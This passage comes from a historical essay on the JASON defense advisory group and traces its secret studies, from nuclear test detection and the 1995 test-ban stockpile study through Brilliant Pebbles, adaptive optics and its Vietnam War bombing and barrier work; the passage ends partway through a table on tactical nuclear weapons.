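The two men who left largely confirmed what the members said about joining, but they were less sure that the government had used them well. By 1986 Fitch was relieved to have no security clearances and worried about how far the Pentagon had used the Jasons. He still thought it important that they gave the Pentagon an outside opinion and did not feel beholden to it.

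Blankenbecler was harsher. He told Aaserud that the government mostly hires consultants to prove its own case, and he refused every suggestion that he rejoin. Still, he did not think scientists should refuse to advise the government altogether. Even without the war, he said, he would have left after a while and perhaps come back later. He believed that career consultants lost touch with the country outside Washington and should go home from time to time and learn more physics.

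## What did access to secrets allow JASON to do, and what did its studies change?

JASON's studies partly support Blankenbecler's complaint that the government mostly hires consultants to prove its own case. Officials used some of the studies that way, but the Jasons also helped to end projects that parts of the government wanted. They could do so because they had seen the same secret material as the projects' supporters.

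### Why secret programs need outside critics

A physicist who publishes a mistaken calculation can expect a rival to point out the error. In a secret program, the only possible critics are people with a clearance and a need to know, and most of them work on the program. If they report a fatal flaw, they may lose their jobs and their agency may lose part of its budget. University scientists have less reason to keep quiet, but without clearances they cannot see the evidence. In *Interview with Sidney Drell* (Palevsky, 2007), Drell, who belonged to JASON from the start, said that people do better when secrecy does not cut them off from criticism, and that this was one thing he and Teller completely agreed on.

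JASON sometimes needs little secret information to find a flaw in a proposal. In 2008, staff of an intelligence committee asked it about the military significance of high-frequency gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space produced by accelerating masses. According to a summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, the group found that the proposed uses were "fundamentally wrong" and that the waves could not threaten the country. It added that such hypothetical threats generally need independent vetting. Evaluating the proposals mainly required a good understanding of gravitational theory, which few intelligence officials have.

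The case for using outsiders with security clearances depends on their independence. In *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, Mello (1995) criticized JASON's 1994 review of the Department of Energy's plan to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. He argued that many of the Jasons, including Drell, had close ties to the department. He also pointed out that the department had not asked which projects were essential or worth their cost, so the answers were of little help in judging the plan. The second criticism is more serious because readers can allow for an adviser's known connections, but they can't learn anything from a comparison that the department never requested.

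### Detecting nuclear tests

In its first decade JASON worked mostly for ARPA, and one of its main subjects was whether a country could cheat on a nuclear test ban. Other countries can detect a test in the atmosphere by collecting the radioactive debris it releases. They detect underground tests mainly by their seismic waves, but earthquakes produce those too.

An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others. Seismometers around the world can detect this difference if the waves are strong enough. The Jasons therefore also studied whether a country could weaken the waves by setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas expands and loses pressure before it reaches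 the walls, so the walls flex without breaking and send out much weaker waves. For a larger bomb, the country would have to dig out more rock without anyone noticing.

This work did not lead directly to a ban on underground tests. The 1963 treaty left them legal, and a 1974 treaty limited them to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT). Many other scientists worked on detection, so JASON's influence on either treaty is hard to separate from theirs. Dyson skipped JASON's summer sessions in 1962 and 1963 to work full-time at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He said in *Interview of Freeman Dyson* (Aaserud, 1986) that the work was much the same in both places, but that at the agency he was closer to things that were real.

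### Can a country trust nuclear weapons that it does not test?

The Jasons had a more visible effect in 1995. President George H. W. Bush had stopped American nuclear tests and the development of new warheads in 1992, and President Clinton wanted a permanent comprehensive test ban. But governments disagreed about what "comprehensive" meant. Some wanted to allow explosions of up to 100 tons, and some American officials argued that they needed tests of several hundred tons to keep confidence in the weapons. The Department of Energy asked JASON how useful tests of different sizes would be.

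Drell led the study and had 13 coauthors. Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*, explains that Drell brought in four people with long careers at the weapons laboratories, including designers from Livermore and Los Alamos and a retired vice president of Sandia, which had made the weapons' other parts. Including them made the group less of an outside body, but it also made it harder for the laboratories to dismiss the result as amateur work.

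A modern thermonuclear weapon explodes in two stages. In the first, called the primary, chemical explosives squeeze a hollow plutonium core until it starts a fission chain reaction. The core contains a gas of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The heat of fission makes the gas fuse, which releases a burst of neutrons that split much more of the plutonium. Physicists call this boosting. Energy from the primary then ignites the second stage, called the secondary, which may fail if the primary is too weak.

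The group therefore looked at each weapon's performance margin, which is the lowest yield designers expect from the primary minus the lowest yield the weapon needs from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers expect at least 8 kilotons and the weapon needs 6. The margin is 2 kilotons, so the weapon will still work if aging reduces the primary's yield by 1 kiloton.

One of the group's suggestions was to replace the gas more often, which widens the margin without a nuclear test. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so gas that is five years old has lost about a quarter of its tritium. If technicians replace it after two and a half years, it never loses more than about 13 percent, and the primary's lowest expected yield goes up.

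Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, then considered what the country could learn from tests at each possible limit.

| Yield of the test | What it could show | Why the group gave it little weight |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 pounds of TNT | Whether the weapon is safe if its explosive goes off by accident at one point | Engineers must change the primary drastically to keep the yield so low, and the arsenal did not need another check of this kind |
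| Up to 100 tons | How fission develops before boosting | It gives a partial and possibly misleading picture of performance |
| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and starts to burn | It helps in the long run only if the tests never stop |
| More than 10 kilotons | Whether a repaired primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | The country would need it only after a very serious fault, which the group did not expect |

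The 500-ton limit had the best argument in its favor. If a primary gets as far as igniting its boost gas, physicists can estimate with some confidence what an identical one would yield with full boosting. But suppose the country stopped such tests after a few years. Twenty years later, a factory might have to rebuild aging parts by a different process, and the old tests would not show directly whether the rebuilt primaries worked. To be useful, the tests would have to continue for as long as the country kept the weapons, and the treaty would no longer be a comprehensive ban.

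Garwin adds that a 500-ton test could miss a problem if the first stage of boosting is less sensitive to small defects than the full explosion. If the first stage is more sensitive, a good weapon could fail the test, and its owners might redesign it and then need full-scale tests of the new version. He also notes that a light weapon with a yield of several hundred tons would be militarily useful, so a treaty that allowed these tests would let countries develop such weapons.

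The group concluded that the United States could have high confidence in its existing weapons and could join a permanent ban, provided the government kept paying for inspection and remanufacture and was ready to leave the treaty if a grave problem appeared. The group based its whole analysis on the assumption that the government would not want new designs.

Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the laboratories. On August 11, 1995, a week after the summary became public, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on explosions of any size. He signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. Finkbeiner credits the study with allowing Clinton to sign, which is too strong if it means he would otherwise have given up on a treaty. A test ban was already his stated goal, France had announced a similar position the day before Clinton's announcement, and the laboratory directors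 also agreed to try to maintain the weapons without tests. The study supported the decision to seek a treaty, and it probably helped cause the decision to set the limit at zero, because officials were arguing about exactly the question it answered.

The Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* objected that Drell had held the opposite view in 1990 and as late as 1992, and that even his new group saw some value in small tests. The group did plainly say that small tests had some value. The 1990 panel that Drell chaired for Congress had looked for ways to make the weapons safer, which could require new designs and therefore tests, while the 1995 study was about keeping the existing designs. This may explain much of Drell's change of mind, though it also shows how much the later conclusion depended on its assumptions.

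### Radio waves for submarines

In the 1970s and early 1980s the navy asked JASON about using extremely long radio waves to reach submarines at great depths. Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity. A wave's strength falls to about 37 percent of its previous value roughly every 250/√f meters, where f is the frequency in cycles per second. At 20,000 cycles per second, a common frequency for naval radio, that distance is about 1.8 meters, and almost none of the signal reaches 100 meters. At 76 cycles per second, which the navy eventually used, the distance is about 29 meters, and 3 percent of the signal's strength remains at 100 meters.

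The low frequency causes other problems. A wave of 76 cycles per second is nearly 4,000 kilometers long, so any antenna the navy can build is far too short to transmit it efficiently. With so few cycles each second, a message also takes a very long time to send, so the finished system did little more than signal submarines to come up for their messages.

*FISH RAGU* ("Fish, Radio-Receiving and Generally Useful"), a 1981 JASON paper, proposed a way around the problem. A self-propelled device weighing 50 kilograms would travel a few meters below the surface, where it could still pick up ordinary naval radio, and relay the message to the submarine by sound. At a radio frequency of 20,000 cycles per second, a receiver three meters down gets almost a fifth of the surface signal.

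The navy's long-wave system originated in the scheme that Christofilos proposed in 1958, before JASON existed. JASON's later studies may have helped the navy refine the system or consider alternatives, but they did not lead the navy to pursue it.

### The tank rail gun

A rail gun uses electric current instead of gunpowder. The current runs along one metal rail, crosses behind the projectile to a second rail, and returns along that one. The resulting magnetic force drives the projectile down the barrel. The army wanted a rail gun for tanks because it could shoot farther and faster than conventional artillery. JASON agreed that it could, but found that making one small enough for a tank would take "too many miracles", as Finkbeiner puts it.

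An example with round numbers (not JASON's) shows the difficulty. A 4-kilogram projectile that leaves a 5-meter barrel at 2,500 meters per second has 12.5 million joules of kinetic energy. If it accelerates steadily, it spends four thousandths of a second in the barrel, so the gun must deliver about 3 billion watts on average, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. A 1,500-horsepower tank engine produces 1.1 million watts and would take at least 11 seconds to supply the energy for one shot. The tank would have to carry equipment to store this energy and release it almost instantly, along with its crew, armor and ammunition.

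The Pentagon's research and engineering office canceled the program on JASON's advice. This is the clearest case of JASON causing a decision, although the evidence is Finkbeiner's brief account. The army's engineers must have known how large their equipment was. JASON, whose members would lose nothing if the program ended, gave the office a judgment on whether the engineers could ever make it fit.

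### Brilliant Pebbles

In 1989 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon agency developing missile defenses, asked JASON to review Brilliant Pebbles, a proposal to put thousands of small interceptors into low orbits. Each would find an enemy missile on its own and destroy it by crashing into it. Earlier designs had grouped ten or more larger interceptors in "garages", which made attractive targets. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* quoted a supporter who said that with thousands of Pebbles in orbit, losing a few would not matter.

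According to Baucom's 2004 history *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, O'Dean Judd, the program's chief scientist, helped arrange the review. He was already sure the idea was sound and wanted a prestigious group to confirm it. Some of his colleagues opposed choosing JASON because they expected it to be biased against the project.

The Jasons spent June and July on the review and liked much of the system. Because the interceptors could act alone, it did not need a few large command satellites that an enemy could destroy. The interceptors would choose targets less efficiently without central command, but the group thought that launching extra ones to compensate would probably cost less than building a central command system. It wrote that "there does not appear to be any obvious technological show-stopper", but in the same sentence it warned that readily available parts might not perform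 well enough, that commercial electronics could fail near nuclear explosions, and that countermeasures were a serious threat. The group listed six types of countermeasure for further study and said that only a full contest between teams of the best attackers and defenders could settle the question.

The secretary of defense gave Congress a simpler version. In a letter printed in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative*, he wrote that JASON and the Defense Science Board, another advisory group, had recommended pursuing Brilliant Pebbles and found no technical "showstoppers". He mentioned their suggested technical improvements but did not name the problems. Judd later told Baucom that the group had chosen the phrase as a categorical endorsement so that the press could not misrepresent its findings.

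The written report does not support Judd's reading. The Jasons recommended more research on interceptors of this kind and found no obvious reason why the technology must fail. They also said that nobody yet knew whether the system would still work after an enemy had tried to defeat it. The secretary's summary was accurate but omitted this uncertainty, the most useful point for Congress.

Other analysts soon showed why the omission mattered. *ASATs vs Brilliant Pebbles*, a paper from the Livermore laboratory, where the idea had originated, compared the cost of the interceptors with the cost of small ground-based weapons that could shoot them down. According to the paper, the attacker would have an advantage of at least 40 to 1 in a general war if the interceptors had no defenses. Under the government's own rule, expanding a missile defense had to cost less than an enemy would spend to overcome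 it. In *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), the GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the official estimates of the system's effectiveness rested on many unproven assumptions.

The Pentagon had spent nearly $1.1 billion on Brilliant Pebbles by November 1993, according to a Department of Defense audit. It had reduced the program to a technology demonstration that January because of limits set by Congress. President Bush had singled out Brilliant Pebbles for particular emphasis in a directive of June 14, 1989, before the Jasons could have finished their review, so JASON did not cause the original decision to go ahead. The review made that decision easier to defend, much as Blankenbecler complained.

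### The laser guide star

Secrecy could also keep useful work from people who had no interest in weapons. By 1975 the Defense Department had asked JASON to study adaptive optics, a way to remove the blur that the atmosphere adds to telescope images. A sensor measures how the air distorts incoming light, and motors bend a flexible mirror to cancel the distortion. The air changes so quickly that the system must make about a thousand corrections a second.

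Dyson calculated how well such a system could perform, as he recalls in Web of Stories' *Adaptive optics and the problems of classification*. Light arrives in separate photons, and a count of N photons has a random error of about √N, so the sensor needs many photons for each correction. Dyson found that the method would work only for objects of magnitude 14 or brighter. In a thousandth of a second, a square meter of mirror collects only some tens of photons from a star of that magnitude. Such a star is far too faint to see with the naked eye, but most objects that astronomers study are fainter still. Sunlit satellites are much brighter, so the method suited the military, which wanted to photograph Soviet satellites. Dyson published his theory in an open journal, and then the military made the whole field secret.

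The Jasons later helped solve the problem of faint objects, but in secret reports. They proposed shining a yellow laser at a layer of sodium atoms about 90 kilometers up. The atoms glow, creating an artificial star, or laser guide star, that a telescope can use to measure the distortion wherever it points. Claire Max, an astronomer at Livermore who became the first woman in JASON in 1983, told UC Santa Cruz (2021) that she knew astronomers needed the technique but could not be told about it. Meanwhile, French astronomers had publicly proposed their own laser guide star.

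Dyson thought that classification had stopped progress "both inside and outside". The military wanted a working system and had little interest in the science, while astronomers saw no point in spending their small budgets to compete with a secret program that had billions. Max, other Jasons and some military scientists lobbied to have the work released. *Faust, My Grandfather, & the Laser Guide Star*, published by the Last Word on Nothing, says that Max and her colleagues at Livermore also built a small version of the system to show that it could work for astronomy. It dates the declassification to 1992, but the air force had made the main results public in 1991.

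Dyson says in Web of Stories' *Claire Max and adaptive optics* that the secrecy lasted about ten years. Astronomers probably lost less than ten years of progress, because they inherited technology the military had paid to develop and test. But for much of that time, the Jasons knew how to solve an important problem in astronomy and could not tell their colleagues.

### Reports that sponsors withhold

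Sponsors can keep a report from the public even when it contains no military secrets. The air force suppressed Project Vista's report in the 1950s. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture sponsored an unclassified JASON study of new ways to estimate crop production. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, reports that the department refused a Freedom of Information Act request for it on the grounds that the study was part of the government's internal deliberations. The study is now in the Federation of American Scientists' public collection. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, classified a 2018 JASON study of satellite performance after somebody had asked for a copy.

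Agencies may sometimes withhold reports to avoid embarrassment. In *JASON: Basic Research at the Pentagon is “Broken”*, the Federation of American Scientists describes a report critical of how the Pentagon managed basic science, originally marked "for official use only". But agencies also have legitimate reasons for withholding reports, such as protecting details of satellites, and officials may not request a study if they expect it to appear in the newspaper. JASON avoided the problem once, in 2020, by assigning itself a study of how universities could reopen their laboratories safely during the COVID-19 pandemic.

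Secrecy also makes it hard for Jasons to defend their work when somebody misuses it. On August 4, 1995, a senator who wanted $50 million for very small nuclear tests quoted the testing study. Garwin says the senator took the passage out of context. The text was unclassified, but the Department of Energy owned it and had not yet cleared it for release. The department gave the full summary to another senator that day, so anyone could check the quotation. Four of the six types of countermeasure against Brilliant Pebbles were classified, so a Jason who thought the secretary's letter misleading could not have fully explained why in public.

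Members accept these limits partly because they want more work. Drell told Palevsky that agencies must have confidence in JASON, and that it was very important that members were not "out there blabbering about what we do". He had contradicted the Pentagon over missile defense in 1970, but that was after an official misstated his views to the Senate. A member has less reason to speak up when a sponsor merely ignores a report or quotes it selectively, and JASON could lose the sponsor if he does.

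### How much did the studies change?

JASON does not formally track the results of its studies, and most of its reports disappear into secret programs. Aftergood (2006) concluded in *The Secret History of the JASONs* that the group's impact was hard to assess. The few cases that outsiders know about are a poor sample, because Jasons and their sponsors have much more reason to mention a study that killed a bad program than one that an official shelved.

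The best evidence of JASON's influence is a decision that went against what the agency that commissioned the study wanted. The rail gun comes closest. Another candidate is the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new nuclear weapon that the George W. Bush administration wanted to build. JASON's studies for the Department of Energy had found the existing stockpile healthy, and Finkbeiner writes that one of them helped defeat the plan. The department's own weapons agency was developing the warhead, so the finding went against what it wanted. But Congress controlled the money and had other reasons to hesitate, so JASON was only one contributor to the result.

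The Jasons suspect they have saved the government billions of dollars by exposing technology that would not work. The figure is possible, since Brilliant Pebbles alone cost more than a billion. But the saving from a canceled program is what the government would have gone on to spend without JASON's advice, and nobody can know that amount, because Congress might have canceled the program anyway, as it might have done with the rail gun a year later.

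Congress has occasionally refused to renew money for a nuclear weapons program until JASON has reviewed it. These refusals show that legislators trust the group and that its reviews can delay spending, but not that the reviews are right. Sponsors could learn more by recording their plans before each study and, a year after it, what they had done. In 1959 the navy's chief asked for part of such a record for the navy's summer studies. An agency could keep the record secret and still use it to learn whether the studies changed its plans or only endorsed them.

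## What did JASON advise during the Vietnam War?

JASON's work on Vietnam is better documented than most of its secret studies. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, became public in 1971. One volume, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, contains long passages from a 1966 summer study, along with memos that officials wrote before and after it. The historians worked from the documents, but they were employed by the department and plainly sided with McNamara against his commanders, so their account is more reliable about who wrote what than about who was right.

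### The summer study of 1966

The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. The campaign was supposed to reduce the flow of soldiers and supplies to the war in South Vietnam, and to persuade the government in Hanoi that the war was doing the North too much harm. In the spring of 1966, four advisers from Harvard and MIT offered to organize a summer study of the war's technical problems. They were Zacharias, the former presidential science advisers Kistiakowsky and Wiesner, and the economist Carl Kaysen.

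McNamara accepted on April 16. Ten days later he told John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who was to oversee the project, that the scientists should consider a "fence" across the infiltration trails, among other things. McNaughton's office had already worked on a plan for such a barrier, but Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, had objected that it would require seven or eight divisions and might take up to four years.

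IDA held the contract and ran the study through JASON. Forty-seven scientists took part, and 20 IDA staff later joined them. On June 13, the scientists met in Wellesley, Massachusetts, to begin ten days of briefings by officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. They then split into four groups, which worked through July and August.

Many of the 47 were not regular Jasons, and members later disagreed about whether it was a JASON study at all. Dyson says in Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam* that a separate group, which called itself JASON East, designed the barrier and only borrowed JASON's administration. Kendall, who helped originate the barrier, said in Aaserud's *Henry Kendall* (1986) that he did not think the study had come from JASON, but that Jasons had largely staffed it. Seymour Deitchman, an IDA analyst who worked on it, gives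 the most detail in *An Insider’s Account*. He says that he and five Jasons, including Kendall, worked out the basic scheme in one afternoon in Massachusetts, and that the main session took place in Santa Barbara, California. Dyson is right that the idea came from outside JASON, but Jasons did much of the design.

They joined for different reasons. Deitchman recalled that the bombing troubled them and that they hoped to help the country find a way out. Kendall remembered that nearly everyone felt the war was going wrong. But Weinberg wrote in *What is JASON?* that some members treated the war as a purely military problem, some thought the best way to end it was to win, and others, including Weinberg, wanted nothing to do with it.

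### Why the bombing was not working

At the end of August the group submitted four reports, which covered the bombing, the enemy's supplies and manpower, the barrier, and the group's overall conclusions. It found that by July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support operations in the South at their current level.

North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth destroying. Most of the military supplies that its forces in the South needed from outside came from the Soviet Union and China, and the North mainly passed them along. The amounts were small enough to use only a fraction of the capacity of its roads and railways. When they designed the barrier, the scientists assumed that trucks would bring 180 tons a day, which they considered a likely upper limit. Trucks carrying two and a half tons each could deliver that in 72 trips.

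North Vietnam's allies were also covering its losses. Intelligence analysts estimated the measurable damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966, while Soviet and Chinese aid in 1965 alone was worth $250 million to $400 million. The country had plenty of underemployed workers to repair roads and bridges. The group thought mining the harbors and bombing more targets would make the war more expensive for Hanoi but probably would not stop it from sending as many men as it chose.

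The scientists also found no sign that the bombing had weakened Hanoi's will to fight. They cited historical and social research showing that a direct attack on a society tends to increase support for its government. They criticized officials for having plenty of figures on bomb damage but no method for relating them to Hanoi's capabilities or decisions. The group saw no firm basis for determining whether "any feasible level of effort" would achieve the American objectives.

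This part of the study relied mostly on economics, history and a careful reading of intelligence reports, and required very little physics. Other officials reached similar conclusions from the same evidence. McNamara told Johnson in October that the intelligence agencies agreed the bombing had neither cut infiltration significantly nor broken Hanoi's will. The scientists contributed by stating the conclusion bluntly, as people who had helped build the country's weapons and had not joined the public criticism of the war.

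That November, in an argument with McNamara's analysts, the Joint Chiefs reasonably objected that the bombing should be judged by how many men and supplies would have reached the South without it. Nobody could measure that, but the scientists' argument did not depend on it, because a country that uses only a small part of its transport capacity can lose much of that capacity and still send as much as before. The scientists accepted that the bombing might impose some limit on the war in the South, though they could not say where the limit was and saw no evidence that Hanoi was close to it.

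Deitchman wrote a short paper for the study on the ground war, which the United States was trying to win by killing enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. He argued that the enemy started most of the fights and so could hold its losses to a level that its recruits would cover. When the group briefed McNaughton, he complained that the figures on casualties and infiltration were too uncertain for him to judge whether his strategy was working. As Deitchman remembered it, McNaughton concluded that the study had failed because it had not proved the strategy right, rather than that he should reconsider the strategy.

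### The barrier

The scientists proposed to stop the flow on the ground instead, along the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam and across the trails through Laos. The barrier would have two parts. One, to stop people on foot, would cover about 100 by 20 kilometers of rugged and almost uninhabited country. The other, to stop trucks, would cover about 100 by 40 kilometers of Laos, where there were fewer alternative roads. If necessary, troops would guard a fence from the eastern end to the sea.

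Aircraft would scatter small mines over the trails and surrounding valleys, and drop acoustic sensors that could pick up an exploding mine or a passing truck. Crews in patrol planes would listen to the sensors day and night. When they heard something, they would direct other aircraft to attack the spot with cluster bombs and more mines. Other crews would take aerial photographs every few days to look for new roads.

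The group described its main innovation as scale. Ordinary minefields were 100 to 200 meters deep, and these would be kilometers deep. The group estimated what the system would need each month:

| Item | Monthly requirement |
|---|---|
| Small mines | 20 million |
| Cluster bombs | 10,000 |
| Acoustic sensors | 1,600, because the batteries lasted two weeks |
| Attack flights | 500 |

The part meant to stop foot traffic included a mined area equivalent to a strip 100 kilometers long and 5 kilometers wide. Twenty million mines a month would be enough to put one on every 25 square meters of that strip. The group also wanted 68 patrol aircraft. It estimated the cost at about $800 million a year, most of it for the mines and cluster bombs.

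The JASON scientists thought the military could install a version of the barrier in a year or so, mostly with existing equipment. But they warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with it after a time "which we cannot estimate, but which we fear may be short". The North Vietnamese could clear the mines, build shelters, fool the sensors and shoot at the aircraft. Better equipment would take 18 months to two years, and the North Vietnamese would eventually overcome that too. The scientists therefore expected a continuing "battle of the barrier", in which each side kept responding to the other's improvements.

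Even if the barrier held, it might not reduce the flow of men and supplies, because the North could send them by sea or through Cambodia. The group also warned that it would be hard to tell whether the barrier worked, because supplies already on the way would keep arriving for some time and the estimates of infiltration were already unreliable. The government had the same difficulty in judging the bombing.

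Deitchman recalled that they told McNamara the barrier had about one chance in twenty of succeeding. He was writing nearly forty years later and warned readers about his memory, and the figure is much gloomier than the written proposal. But McNamara certainly knew that the designers had serious doubts.

### What McNamara did with the advice

The scientists presented their results in Washington on August 30. Only McNamara's office, Joint Chiefs chairman General Earle Wheeler, and Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow received copies. At one of the briefings, according to Deitchman, McNamara cut the speakers off, said he had read the report, and turned to pages he had marked. Most of his questions were about the barrier. On September 6 he flew to Massachusetts to discuss it further with some of the group.

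McNamara already had doubts about the bombing. He had supported attacks on North Vietnam's oil storage that summer, and the results had disappointed him. The official historians think the study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on him, and he used many of its arguments that autumn. But he was already looking for an alternative when he received the study, and he had asked the group to examine the one it recommended.

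Admiral Sharp called the barrier impracticable on September 13. The Joint Chiefs worried that it would take money from their existing programs. McNamara still moved quickly, and on September 15 he put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of building it. The historians found no sign that McNamara had formally raised the barrier with Johnson by then.

Restraining the bombing required the president's agreement. On October 14, after visiting Vietnam, McNamara wrote to Johnson recommending both parts of the scientists' advice. He wanted to build the barrier, which he now expected to cost about $1 billion, and to hold the bombing at its current level of 12,000 attack flights a month, up from 4,000 at the end of 1965. He argued that the last 1,000 flights, and perhaps the last 5,000, no longer made a significant difference, although about four men and four aircraft were lost for every 1,000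 flights, which also cost about $20 million. He also suggested stopping the bombing of all or part of the North at a suitable moment to encourage negotiations.

The Joint Chiefs dissented the same day and asked him to pass their views to Johnson. They called the bombing one of the president's two "trump cards", blamed its disappointing results on target restrictions, and wanted fewer of them. George Carver, a CIA official, agreed that more attacks on roads would achieve little, but thought that closing the port of Haiphong and continuously cutting the railways to China could have a significant effect. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, had become less hostile to the barrier by late October but, according to McNaughton, feared that its main purpose was to justify ending the bombing.

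Johnson waited until after the November elections to approve McNamara's proposal to keep the bombing at its existing level. The study probably helped McNamara prevail, since he had borrowed so much of its reasoning. But during 1967 the Joint Chiefs pressed for new targets, with support in Congress, and Johnson gradually approved them. According to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, by the end of October American aircraft had hit all but 5 of the 57 targets the Chiefs had sought in August. By early December American aircraft had dropped 864,000 tons of bombs on North Vietnam, more than American forces dropped in the Pacific during the Second World War.

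In 1967 McNamara had JASON bring back many of the same people to study the bombing again. They delivered their report in mid-December, after he had decided to leave the Pentagon. They again found that the bombing had had no measurable effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war. It had caused more than $370 million in damage, but North Vietnam's allies had supplied almost $600 million in economic aid and another $1 billion in military aid. Hanoi had sent more than 86,000 men south in 1966. The group compared nine bombing strategies, including mining the ports and attacking the dikes, and could not devise one that would reduce the number of men reaching the South. It also found that the bombing had raised morale in South Vietnam, but only temporarily after each escalation.

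Paul Warnke, who had succeeded McNaughton, had the authors correct some errors of logic before he forwarded the report in January 1968. He wrote that the report and a recent Pentagon study of a possible bombing halt together showed that even a long pause would not add much to the enemy's strength in the South. His summary was too confident, because the Pentagon study, by the Joint Staff and his own office, had warned that a halt would let Hanoi substantially increase the flow of men and supplies.

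Johnson partly curtailed the bombing that March. The official historians say that these studies laid the "analytical groundwork" for his decision. That is plausible, but the studies' influence is hard to separate from that of other events. In late January the enemy had launched the Tet offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam, and an antiwar senator was challenging Johnson for his party's nomination. The scientists had been making the same argument since August 1966, and Johnson had still expanded the campaign in 1967.

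### How the military used the barrier

Starbird's organization took a deliberately dull name, the Defense Communications Planning Group. According to Brown and colleagues, the part of the barrier meant for trucks was operating in Laos by late 1967 under the name Igloo White. Jets dropped sensors that detected sound or ground vibrations and transmitted signals by radio. A patrol plane relayed the signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom, Thailand, where a computer summarized them so that officers could plan air strikes. The pilots usually did not see their targets.

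The part meant for people on foot had a different history. In early 1968 North Vietnamese troops besieged the American base at Khe Sanh, near the demilitarized zone, and the military put the sensors around it. The base's marine artillery officer had visited the scientists in Santa Barbara, and Deitchman says he knew exactly how to use the sensors to find enemy positions and fire on them. Deitchman, who had helped bring the sensors to Khe Sanh, calls them very instrumental in ending the siege. They probably did help, but the Americans also bombarded the surrounding area very heavily.

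American ground forces then adopted sensors as standard equipment. Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told senators in 1969 that no enemy force had gotten through a sensor field. He was responsible for the program, and he was not addressing the more important issue of how much still reached the South by other routes. In the spring of 1972, the North Vietnamese attacked inside South Vietnam with tanks and other heavy equipment. If the barrier was supposed to keep Hanoi from supplying a large force in the South, it had failed. It may still have made supplying that force slower and more expensive, but the scientists had warned that this effect would be hard to measure.

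Deitchman says the barrier was meant to reduce the pressure to bomb the North, but the military got the barrier and continued the bombing. Igloo White gave US aircraft more targets in Laos, and its sensors were useful to commanders who had never accepted the argument against bombing the North.

This happened partly because different people had to act on the two halves of the advice. McNamara could set up an engineering project on his own authority, and it soon had a general, a budget and contractors. To limit the bombing, he had to persuade Johnson to overrule the military and then keep him persuaded. McNamara argued for both and lost on the bombing. Because the scientists had made the technical proposal separately, the government could build it without accepting the reason for it.

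The group might have done better to submit the bombing assessment alone. Officials could then have drawn only criticism of the bombing from the study. But McNamara would have had less to offer Johnson in October, when he was arguing against a larger air campaign and needed to show another way to fight infiltration. The group could also have recommended the barrier only on condition that the bombing stopped. That would have put its intention on record, though the group could not have held Johnson to the condition.

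Some of the scientists kept working on the system. Garwin and Kendall traveled to Vietnam in February 1968 in connection with the new equipment. Kistiakowsky led a group of scientists advising the Pentagon on the project, but he eventually resigned, and Kendall followed. Kendall told Aaserud that the government was paying no real attention to the facts, and that JASON's final impact on the war was "essentially nil". He meant JASON's effect on policy, since the equipment was plainly in use.

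Others wanted to extend the technology. The Pentagon had planned to close Starbird's old organization in 1971, having shown that the sensors worked. The organization's new director told Congress that scientific advisers had persuaded Foster to reconsider, and he named six, including Deitchman and three Jasons: Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis, who was then JASON's chairman. The organization's new job was to develop sensors for use around the world. By then, at least some of the advisers valued the technology regardless of what happened to the bombing.

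### The study of nuclear weapons

Four Jasons also examined whether the United States should use tactical nuclear weapons in the war. They were Dyson, Weinberg, and the Chicago scientists Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright. In the interview *What is JASON?* (2003), Dyson said they began after a party in the spring of 1966, where a senior officer close to Johnson suggested that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson could not tell whether he was joking. In the Web of Stories recording, he identified the man as Maxwell Taylor, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs who was advising Johnson.

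Weinberg remembered a rumor that somebody in the Pentagon or White House was pushing for the weapons. Deitchman had often heard military planners say that "a few nukes" would close the mountain passes from North Vietnam into Laos. He speculated that McNamara might have asked for the study. In these accounts, the idea was circulating informally, and because JASON could choose its own subjects, the four did not have to wait for an official request.

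*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) considers only attacks on military targets in the area of the ground fighting, with as few civilian casualties as practicable. It excludes the destruction of North Vietnam's or China's civilian economy. Dyson and his colleagues wrote that they wanted to avoid "political and moral judgments" as far as possible, though they included a short section on political consequences. The study took a total of three months' work, and they described almost all their conclusions as tentative.

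Weinberg later explained that ethical arguments would have made the analysis look biased, and that readers would have thought themselves just as able to judge the ethics. He said the work was honest but that the results were "pretty much what we expected". He would not have helped to write the study if he had expected different results, for the ethical reasons that it left out. A reader in 1967 could not have known this. It does not make the calculations wrong, but the decision to do the study was less neutral than its text.

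The authors looked at what the weapons could do to each kind of target.

| Target | What nuclear weapons could do | What limited their value |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | Stop large, concentrated formations | The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover |
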